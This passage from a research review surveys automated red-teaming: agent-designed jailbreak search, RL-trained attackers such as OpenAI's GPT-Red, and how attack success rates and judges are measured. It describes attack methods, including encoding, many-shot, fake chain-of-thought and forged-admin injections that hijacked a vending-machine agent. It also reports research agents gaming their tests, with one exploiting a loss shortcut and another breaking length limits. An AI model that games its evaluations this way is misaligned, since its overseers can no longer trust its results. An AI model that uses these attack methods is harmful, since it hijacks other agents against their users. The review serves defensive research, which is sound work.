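The unrestricted AutoRISE agent wrote eight new techniques in the ablation, but the researchers say each fuses two or more existing ones. The main search against frontier models is a better example of adding new attacks. The original techniques had stalled at success rates of 1–2%. After about 100 cycles, the agent introduced an encoding attack that worked on GPT-5.4. About 20 cycles later, it added a many-shot attack, which relies on a long run of examples, that worked on o4-mini. These two attacks account for 97%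 of the successes in AutoRISE-Frontier. But Anthropic had published a report on many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, which *EvoFlint* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, lists among its references, and the starting file already included simpler encoding and few-shot attacks. The agent itself kept searching through a long period of little success, worked out which attack suited which model, and wrote the rule that sent each attack to the right target.

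*Claudini* (2026) examines the question most directly, though only for attacks that need the target's weights. The researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published optimisation methods and asked them for a better one. Against a safety-filter model from OpenAI, the agents' best method succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. When the researchers traced how each version developed from earlier ones, they found that most of the progress came from merging published methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck.

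They also removed the library, leaving the agents with one basic method and internet access. The agents were minimising a loss, which measures how far an attack is from forcing a chosen output. Without the library, Claude Opus 4.6's loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, even though it found a published method online to build on. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

Some of the agents' most surprising ideas were ways to game the test. GPT-5.5 took eight attempts to find a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop. In one search, Opus ran out of real improvements and began to break the limits on the attack's length. Its scores improved on the training task but not on held-out ones. A search that rewards novelty needs safeguards against such workarounds, and AutoRISE's locked harness prevents only some of them.

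#### Revision, combination and discovery compared

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ways of making a new attack, so its results can be used to compare them. It converted 47 published jailbreaks into programs with a common interface, much as AutoRedTeamer's strategy proposer does with the papers it selects. A coding agent then revised single programs, combined pairs, or wrote new ones without being assigned any to start from. RedDarwin kept a new program only if it beat the relevant existing ones on 50 goals and four target models.

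Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One old encoding attack went from 0.5% to 60.5%, so an attack that has stopped working may still contain a good idea.

RedDarwin uses this when it chooses which programs to combine. It rates a parent by the success of its offspring instead of its own. If R(c) is the success rate of offspring c, the system draws a number for each parent from the distribution

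Beta(1 + sum of R(c), 1 + sum of (1 − R(c)))

and favors parents with high draws. This is Thompson sampling again, as in MemoAttack. A parent whose three offspring scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets Beta(3.4, 1.6), with a mean of 3.4/5 = 0.68, however badly the parent does alone. AutoRedTeamer's 30% test has no such provision, so it could turn away an attack that is weak by itself and valuable in combination.

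Ma and colleagues tested the best programs of each type on 50 new goals, using the four original targets and three models the search had never attacked. The success rates below are averages of their published results for each type.

| Type of program | During development | New goals, all seven models | New goals, three unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5 published attacks | 50% | 38% | 38% |
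| Best 5 revisions | 85% | 73% | 66% |
| Best 3 combinations | 98% | 85% | 72% |
| Best 3 new programs | 97% | 72% | 55% |

The new programs matched the combinations during development, but their performance fell much more when the goals and models changed. They may exploit quirks of the four development targets, while the combinations inherit parts that had already worked elsewhere. With only three programs in each group, one bad result moves the average a lot. "New" means only that the agent was not assigned parent programs, and it could still read every existing program before writing its own.

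In these studies, most progress appears to come from recombining existing attacks, and real invention has been rare so far. Revised versions of published attacks still succeed against current models, so a developer who has blocked an attack in its original form should expect variants of it. The reliance on recombination also makes a good starting library more valuable, and program search doesn't replace AutoRedTeamer's method of drawing on new papers.

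Agents could do better at designing new attacks than they did in these studies. Claudini describes its results as a lower bound, partly because its agents could test only complete attacks, whereas a person would try half-formed ideas and watch how they fail. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which did much of the design work in these studies, are no longer the strongest models available. To test invention properly, reviewers would need to look for the closest published precedent for each attack without knowing whether a person or a machine designed it. Human researchers also build on earlier methods, and none of these studies measured how often they design an attack without a precedent.

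## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Training stores an attacker's experience in its weights, whereas a memory stores it in a record that people can read, edit or give to another model. A trained attacker can apply what it has learned to a new goal without looking anything up. However, nobody can select a bad lesson in the weights and delete it, and later training can overwrite useful lessons.

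In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attacker's reward depends mainly on whether the target misbehaves.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, as the early one that kept asking about "invisible" things did. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) observes that earlier methods usually achieved variety or effectiveness, but not both. Its method first generates a varied set of goals, then trains an attacker to pursue them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a later attacker of this kind, which the company used against its browser agent. GPT‑Red, which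 OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. It started from GPT‑5.5 and took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT‑5 model.

### How GPT‑Red trains

In one scenario, an agent searches the web for its user, and GPT‑Red can replace one search result to try to make the agent upload private data. In other scenarios, it controls the body of an email, a banner on a web page or a few unimportant files. It can't change the user's instructions or how the search tool works, because a real attacker couldn't either. OpenAI built most of these scenarios by adding an attacker to tasks it already used for training its models, which gave it many fairly realistic scenarios.

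GPT‑Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter. It also has a tool for trying out attacks on the defender, as OpenAI calls the target during training. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal.
2. GPT‑Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of queries.
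3. GPT‑Red submits one final attack, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
6. The system scores both sides and updates the weights of both models.

The trial runs often give GPT‑Red more information than an outsider would get. It may receive a record of everything the defender did after reading the attack and the probability the defender assigned to each token. It can also write code that tests many variations at once.

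The checks in step 4 matter because reinforcement learning would otherwise reward attacks that succeed by cheating. The checks can require an attack to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay under a length limit. If GPT‑Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the user needs. In the jailbreak scenarios, the checks reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation. They also reject conversations that no plausible user would have.

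OpenAI calls the checks highly effective based on its own inspection, but it gives no error rate. Some doubtful successes still pass, including edge cases that expose a badly written rule more than a weakness in the defender. In one scenario, the defender was told never to output Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the answer as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such edge cases.

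### Rewards for both sides

For prompt injection, GPT‑Red is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. GPT‑Red is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

The defender's reward has to include performance on the user's task, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this problem by mixing harmless requests into co-training and rewarding the defender for answering them well.

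OpenAI doesn't publish its exact rewards, but *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does. Its system trains an attacker alongside a defender built on Qwen3.5‑9B, a small open model. The attacker can plant several injections during one task and adapt later ones to what the defender has done so far.

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 1 | −1 |
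| The attack fails and the defender finishes the task | 0.05 | 1 |
| The attack fails and the defender doesn't finish | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The 0.05 is for writing attacks in the correct format, and drops to 0 if the attacker doesn't. If a defender finishes a share a of its tasks safely and falls for attacks in a share b, its average reward is

a − b − 0.2(1 − a − b)

A defender that refuses every task averages a reward of −0.2. Attempting tasks earns a higher average whenever the share finished safely is more than two-thirds of the share in which the defender falls for an attack. For example, a defender that finishes 45% of tasks safely and falls for attacks in the other 55% averages −0.1. These rewards therefore strongly discourage refusal, and a developer who feared hijacking more than unfinished work would want a larger penalty for hijacking.

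### Why GPT‑Red faces many defenders

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against, but it did worse against others and was also more likely to repeat itself.

OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, OpenAI tried the attacks that had worked against one on the other eight. They often failed, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had tailored them. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an attack that works once can fail on a second run against the same model.

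Training against a defender that keeps changing could also make an attacker worse at beating earlier versions of that defender. OpenAI tested for this by running attackers saved at different stages of training against defenders saved at different stages. The later attackers did better than the earlier ones against nearly all of the defenders, old and new.

CoER trains its attacker and defender against past versions of each other as well as current ones. When both sides trained this way, the attacker succeeded 65.7% of the time against the original, untrained defender. The rate was 63.1% when only the attacker trained against past opponents and 58.2% when only the defender did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ordering is more believable than the exact gaps.

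### Revising one attack or starting afresh

The trial tool lets GPT‑Red build on its failures. To test whether this helps, OpenAI compared an untrained attacker writing independent attacks with the same attacker seeing the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both setups allowed the same number of calls to the defender. The test used conflicts between instructions of different priority, such as a user's message that contradicts the developer's rules, and counted a scenario as a success if at least one attempt worked.

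Sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their lead widened as the number of calls grew. PAIR, by contrast, did best with many short conversations. Newer models seem to make better use of feedback. The sequential attacker also received more information per call, including judges' comments, so the result is evidence for the whole setup rather than for revision alone.

Training raises the attacker's success rate beyond what access to the tool provides. With the same number of tool calls, GPT‑Red had a higher success rate than a prompted GPT‑5.5, and it also tended to use the tool more.

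### GPT‑Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT‑Red with people on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. Contestants could see the agent's reply and try again before submitting.

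OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally, with GPT‑5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT‑Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. A prompted GPT‑5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. With the trial tool it did much better, but still worse than GPT‑Red. Part of the gap between GPT‑Red and the human contestants therefore comes from the tool rather than the training.

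The 13% figure for humans is also hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, and 109 of these had beaten GPT‑5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so contestants must have beaten GPT‑5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. Unless OpenAI's version of the contest differed a lot from the original, 13% can't be the share of scenarios that people broke. It is more likely an average over individual human attacks, since OpenAI's paper refers to average success rates. In that case, OpenAI compared the typical human attack with the end product of GPT‑Red's search.

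The contest was also not designed to measure the best people could do against GPT‑5.1. Contestants divided their effort among 13 models whose names were hidden, and the organisers added GPT‑5.1 only for the second main wave. OpenAI cautions that GPT‑Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison is good evidence that GPT‑Red can break a 2025 model in most of these scenarios, but much weaker evidence that it is six times as good as a skilled person with the same access and time.

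OpenAI's claim that GPT‑Red invents attacks also needs some qualification, because people may have found the best-known example first. This is the fake chain of thought, in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team described it as a whole new class of attack. But human contestants were already using fake reasoning in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 uses, with a success rate of 4.3%, the highest of the strategies they identified. OpenAI says its discovery was independent but doesn't date it, so it's unclear who was first.

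#### Two tests on working agents

In one test, GPT‑Red attacked an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT‑Red had a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation of it. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included forged details that made a message appear to come from an administrator. This is OpenAI's clearest evidence that attacks found in simulation can work on a live system, though few outsiders would have such a close simulation.

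In the other test, GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.5 each attacked a coding agent based on GPT‑5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that neither attacker had seen. Both had a kind of memory that let them carry lessons from one task to the next. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as GPT‑Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT‑Red went on to solve harder ones. OpenAI ran each attacker three times, but with only ten tasks, the size of GPT‑Red's advantage is uncertain. The pattern suggests that training helps mainly on tasks where a good general model gets stuck.

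### How robust GPT‑5.6 became

OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT‑Red's training run on its GPT‑5 models, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier models as on later ones. Some of the later models had an advantage because OpenAI had already trained them on attacks from GPT‑Red's predecessors. That training began with GPT‑5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT‑5.3 according to the announcement.

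GPT‑5.6 trained on attacks from GPT‑Red itself. The table converts OpenAI's results into attack success rates, so lower figures mean a more robust model.

| Test of GPT‑5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% (GPT‑5.1: 94.8%) |
| GPT‑Red in the 2025 contest scenarios | below 4% |
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
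| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is a better guide to how GPT‑5.6 handles new attacks than the 0.05% featured in the announcement. For part of this test, OpenAI ranked GPT‑Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. The tests are deliberately hard, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score, but attacks in the worst category still succeeded almost half the time.

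The GPT‑5.6 result on the contest scenarios isn't directly comparable to GPT‑Red's 84% on GPT‑5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, whereas the GPT‑5.6 figure is an average over attempts, so repeated tries don't raise it. The improvement is still large, and OpenAI reports that it did not come from refusing legitimate requests or losing general ability.

The saved human attacks are the best evidence that doesn't rely on GPT‑Red's own style of attack. But people wrote them for 2025 models, without having seen GPT‑5.6, so a new contest against GPT‑5.6 would be a harder test.

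### What GPT‑Red may miss and what outsiders can't check

OpenAI says GPT‑Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images, and attacks spread over several turns. Its results are therefore mainly about prompt injections in text. GPT‑Red also attacks one designated place in a task, so its training largely excludes campaigns that plant pieces of an attack in several tools or websites.

OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red internal to keep its capabilities from hostile users. This is sensible, but it means one company owns the attacker, the target, the training data and most of the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT‑Red on another company's model to see whether it depends on quirks of the GPT family, which supplied both the attacker's starting weights and the past models it trained against. Outsiders also can't measure how often the validity checks fail, or search the training data for scenarios that resemble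 the tests.

OpenAI was one of the companies that helped design the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attack data on its own models. OpenAI states that GPT‑Red's training scenarios differed from the contest's and lists the human attacks as held out from GPT‑5.6. Readers have to take these statements on trust, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

Outsiders can still test the finished model. Dziemian and colleagues have published their evaluation kit without most of the attacks, so other researchers can run their own attackers against a new model in the same scenarios. In a post on external testing, OpenAI says that since GPT‑4 it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models by outside teams using their own methods. Such tests can show that GPT‑5.6 is robust, but they don't establish how much of that robustness is due to GPT‑Red.

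Developers can also use an attacker that someone else has trained. Anthropic has used Shade, a trained attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to evaluate its models. The attacker and the target then come from different companies, though the public still can't inspect either one.

### How much a trained opponent adds

OpenAI tested self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other, on a smaller GPT‑5 model. It trained the defender against one of three opponents: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker with the trial tool, or an attacker that was learning at the same time. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct injections.

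In a similar comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested each version of CoER's defender against the same attacker on 1,187 cases in seven domains. The attacker adapted during a task, but its weights stayed fixed.

| Training of the defender | Attack success rate | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Self-play against the latest attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
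| Self-play against latest and past attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Self-play protected the defender better than training on fixed attacks, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Most of the improvement came in the last step, when the defender learned to imitate 5,760 examples of safe behaviour, most of them from two larger models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The trained attackers also contributed to this step by attacking the larger models while those models produced the examples. In a matched comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that both the earlier self-play and the examples collected under attack improved the final defender.

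The 0.2% applies to an attacker that could not train against the finished defender. CoER is also much smaller than GPT‑Red, and self-play may achieve more with stronger models and more computing power. But the experiment suggests that a developer needs examples of safely completed tasks as well as a good attacker, because a reward indicates that the defender has failed but not how to finish the task safely.

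The attacker in *CoDeL* (2026) improves through a tree search that combines and mutates earlier injections, while training changes only the defender's weights. PISmith, RL‑Hammer and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) train the attacker instead.

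## Computing attack success rates and deciding when they can be compared

OpenAI's figures of 84% for GPT‑Red and 13% for human contestants probably measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such mismatches undermine many published comparisons. It examines when two attack success rates can support the claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger.

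They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part, because the survival rates cover different lengths of time.

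An attack success rate is computed from particular goals, attempts and verdicts, but people use it to draw conclusions about something more general, such as how often an attack would succeed on harmful requests of a certain kind. To define that general quantity, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which population of goals matters, and what the attacker may do. The experiment then approximates the definition of success with a judge and the population of goals with a benchmark, and either approximation can be poor.

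### Three rates from the same verdicts

An attack success rate is usually a share of goals, not of attacks. A researcher who tries several attacks on each goal can combine the verdicts in more than one way. In this invented example, the researcher tries each of three jailbreak templates once on each of five goals.

| Template | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
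| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| At least one template | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The average over all 15 attempts is 47%, the best single template scores 60%, and the share of goals for which at least one template succeeded is 100%. The 60% matters to someone worried about a single prompt that anyone could copy, and the 100% matters to someone worried about a determined attacker with one goal. But papers call all three the attack success rate, and even more specific labels are used inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known study used "Top-1" for the type of figure that is 100% here, while another used it for the type that is 60%.

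### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

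The last column comes from a real comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. One of these is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. They drew 8 answers from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. They compared this with GCG, which took 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to the request and then got a single answer from the target.

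Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 with 392 answers per goal, and GCG scored 0.31 with one. A goal with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective, but that doesn't follow from these scores. Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that GCG is better, but they suggest a fairer test in which GCG would also get 392 tries, using the intermediate strings it produced.

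They also reran the experiment on the same 100 goals, drawing 49 answers at every setting. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the answers became more random. So at most settings, more randomness produced at least one successful attack on more goals without making a typical answer more likely to succeed.

Two sets of goals can have the same one-shot success rate but very different rates after repeated attempts, depending on how success is distributed across the goals. In an invented example, an attack always succeeds on 20 of the 100 goals in one set and never succeeds on the other 80. In a second set of 100, it succeeds 80% of the time on 20 goals and 5% of the time on the other 80. Both sets have a one-shot rate of 20%. With 49 independent attempts per goal, and a goal counted as a success if any attempt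 works, the first set still scores 20% and the second scores about 94%.

#### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. On the first attempt, ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, had a higher success rate than random changes to letters and capitals. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

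Few researchers can run 1,000 attempts per goal, so Feng and colleagues worked out how to predict the result from fewer. Simply putting each goal's observed success rate into the formula above gives too low a figure, because a goal with no successes so far gets a p of zero and is predicted never to succeed. A goal with a true p of 0.1% has a 90% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000.

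Feng and colleagues instead assume that p varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. From n attempts per goal they estimate the distribution's parameter α, which describes how many goals have a p close to zero. They then predict the rate at a larger number N:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. In the reported tests, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the true rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

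The formulas assume that attempts are independent. PAIR, TAP and AutoRedTeamer revise an attack after each failure, so their later attempts may be better than the first or may only repeat it. For such systems, researchers have to measure directly how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

### Plain repetition as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, an attack has to do better than simply repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested such repetition on 160 requests from a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues had given each jailbreak around 50 tries per goal but the unmodified request only one.

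Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the two studies' results can't be compared directly because they come from different judges, although they expect the judges to agree on most answers.

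Two other problems keep the result from proving that the jailbreaks were useless. Many of the 160 requests are harmless, so a model should answer them anyway, and 50 answers give the judge 50 chances to make a mistake. But both problems affect the jailbreaks' scores too. The experiment shows that a best-of-50 score means little without a score for repeating the plain request 50 times to compare it with. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to the request before each try, is a harder baseline to beat.

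### Benchmark goals that are not harmful

In Chu and colleagues' study, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the plain requests at the first attempt, and Vicuna 7B complied with 52%. The rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests. One in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Answering either would not violate the companies' usage policies under any reasonable reading. They then compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. A helpful answer would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly comply with it for two, and the other seven were borderline.

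Many of the political requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate, audience or issue. Llama 3 often replied with generic advice or asked for details, and it refused the only clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. That success rate is weak evidence of whether the models would break the ban.

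Harmless goals also hide differences between models. If a share h of the goals is harmless and every model answers those, a model with a true success rate of a will score

h + (1 − h) × a

With h at 30%, models with true rates of 10% and 20% score 37% and 44%. The second model is twice as vulnerable as the first, but its score is only about 19% higher.

Comparing categories within a benchmark is risky for a similar reason. A model may score worse on adult content than on hate speech only because the two sets of requests differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests reflect what users send, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in use.

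Benchmark designers can check their goals before running any attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by their resistance to jailbreaks, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had two outside experts rate each of 180 technical requests on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful an answer would be, and whether an innocent rewording could get the same information. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives. For those subjects, the team also sent the plain requests to the target models, which refused nearly all of them and nearly always recognised them as harmful.

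### How judge errors distort the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If a is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. They give the scores and the judge's accuracy, and the two error terms can be calculated from these.

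| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = **0.46** | 0.45 + 0.15 = **0.60** |

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge labels its answers harmful more readily, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

In practice, a judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Judges may also be less accurate on longer answers. HarmBench reports that success rates fell as answers grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect judge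 error, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer shouldn't make it harmless.

#### Correcting for the errors

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The error rates have to be measured on the same target and the same kind of attack, so someone has to label a sample of answers by hand for each combination of target and attack type.

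If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the formula simplifies:

difference in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × difference in a

If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on both sides of a comparison, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. The ranking stays the same as long as the judge does better than chance. A difference in the judge's error rates between the two sides therefore matters more than how often it is wrong overall.

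*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, includes a check of this kind. A person labelled 250 answers from four experimental conditions, with extra answers near the judge's cut-off. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the person's would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points and left the main rankings the same.

With 240 goals and a measured attack success rate of 82%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Testing ten times as many goals would cut that to under two points, but it wouldn't reduce any bias in the judge.

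#### Errors add up over repeated attempts

In a best-of-K test, one false positive from the judge is enough to turn a failed goal into a success. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in K safe answers would be 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. A judge with an FPR of 2% would wrongly count 64% of failed goals as successes after 50 attempts. Errors on similar answers tend to be correlated, so the real figure is probably lower, but it still rises with the number of attempts.

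*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and collected more than 6,000 human labels. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 tries per goal, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

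The correction is rough. It accounts for false positives but not for successes the judge missed. It may also lower Best-of-N's success rate too much, because Best-of-N can produce several flagged answers for one goal and only one needs to be a real success. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

### How reliable current judges are

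*A Coin Flip for Safety* also concludes that judges do little better than chance on answers produced under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%. But the researchers labelled only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result shows that judges are poor at catching each other's false positives, not that half of all verdicts are wrong. Asking several judges is still unlikely to fix the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

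Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results with more ordinary samples. Mu tested six judges on 400 labelled answers to five kinds of attack, and on 330 answers with refusals already removed. Mu used the same general-purpose model for every judge that needed one. The table gives accuracy for four of the six judges.

| Judge | How it decides | 400 answers | 330 non-refusals |
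|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for refusal, then rates the quality of the answer | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | A trained model answers yes or no | 88.3% | not given in the text |
| JailbreakBench | A prompted model gives one overall verdict | not given in the text | 85.5% |

The accuracy figures in the last column make the judges look better than they are. Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that always said "failed" would score 78%. Of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as successes, 35% were not. Its overall success rate was still close to the true rate because false positives and missed successes partly cancelled out. The other figures that Mu reports imply that it flagged about 85 answers, compared with 73 real successes. A judge can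 therefore give developers a roughly correct rate while being wrong about which answers were successes.

JADES did best on both samples. Its developers created the larger one, which may have favored it, but the developers of a rival judge built the other. Most of the targets in both samples are models from 2024 or earlier, so accuracy on answers from current models could differ.

#### A judge that misses successes

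Judges can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Timm and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if its automated scores for compliance, relevance and amount of harmful content all pass a threshold. They checked this rule against 600 hand-labelled attempts and rechecked every disagreement without knowing the earlier labels. The rule counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. By the formula above, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would have a measured rate of about 39%.

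They also break the errors down by target and subject, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The judge missed 11.4% of successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it scores above 75% in a subject. If the judge missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count. The team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses a smaller share of the strongest attacks' successes. But finding none in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

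These error rates depend on how the team chose the sample. For the two more vulnerable models, the sample contained equal numbers of attempts the judge had passed and attempts it had failed, unlike a normal run.

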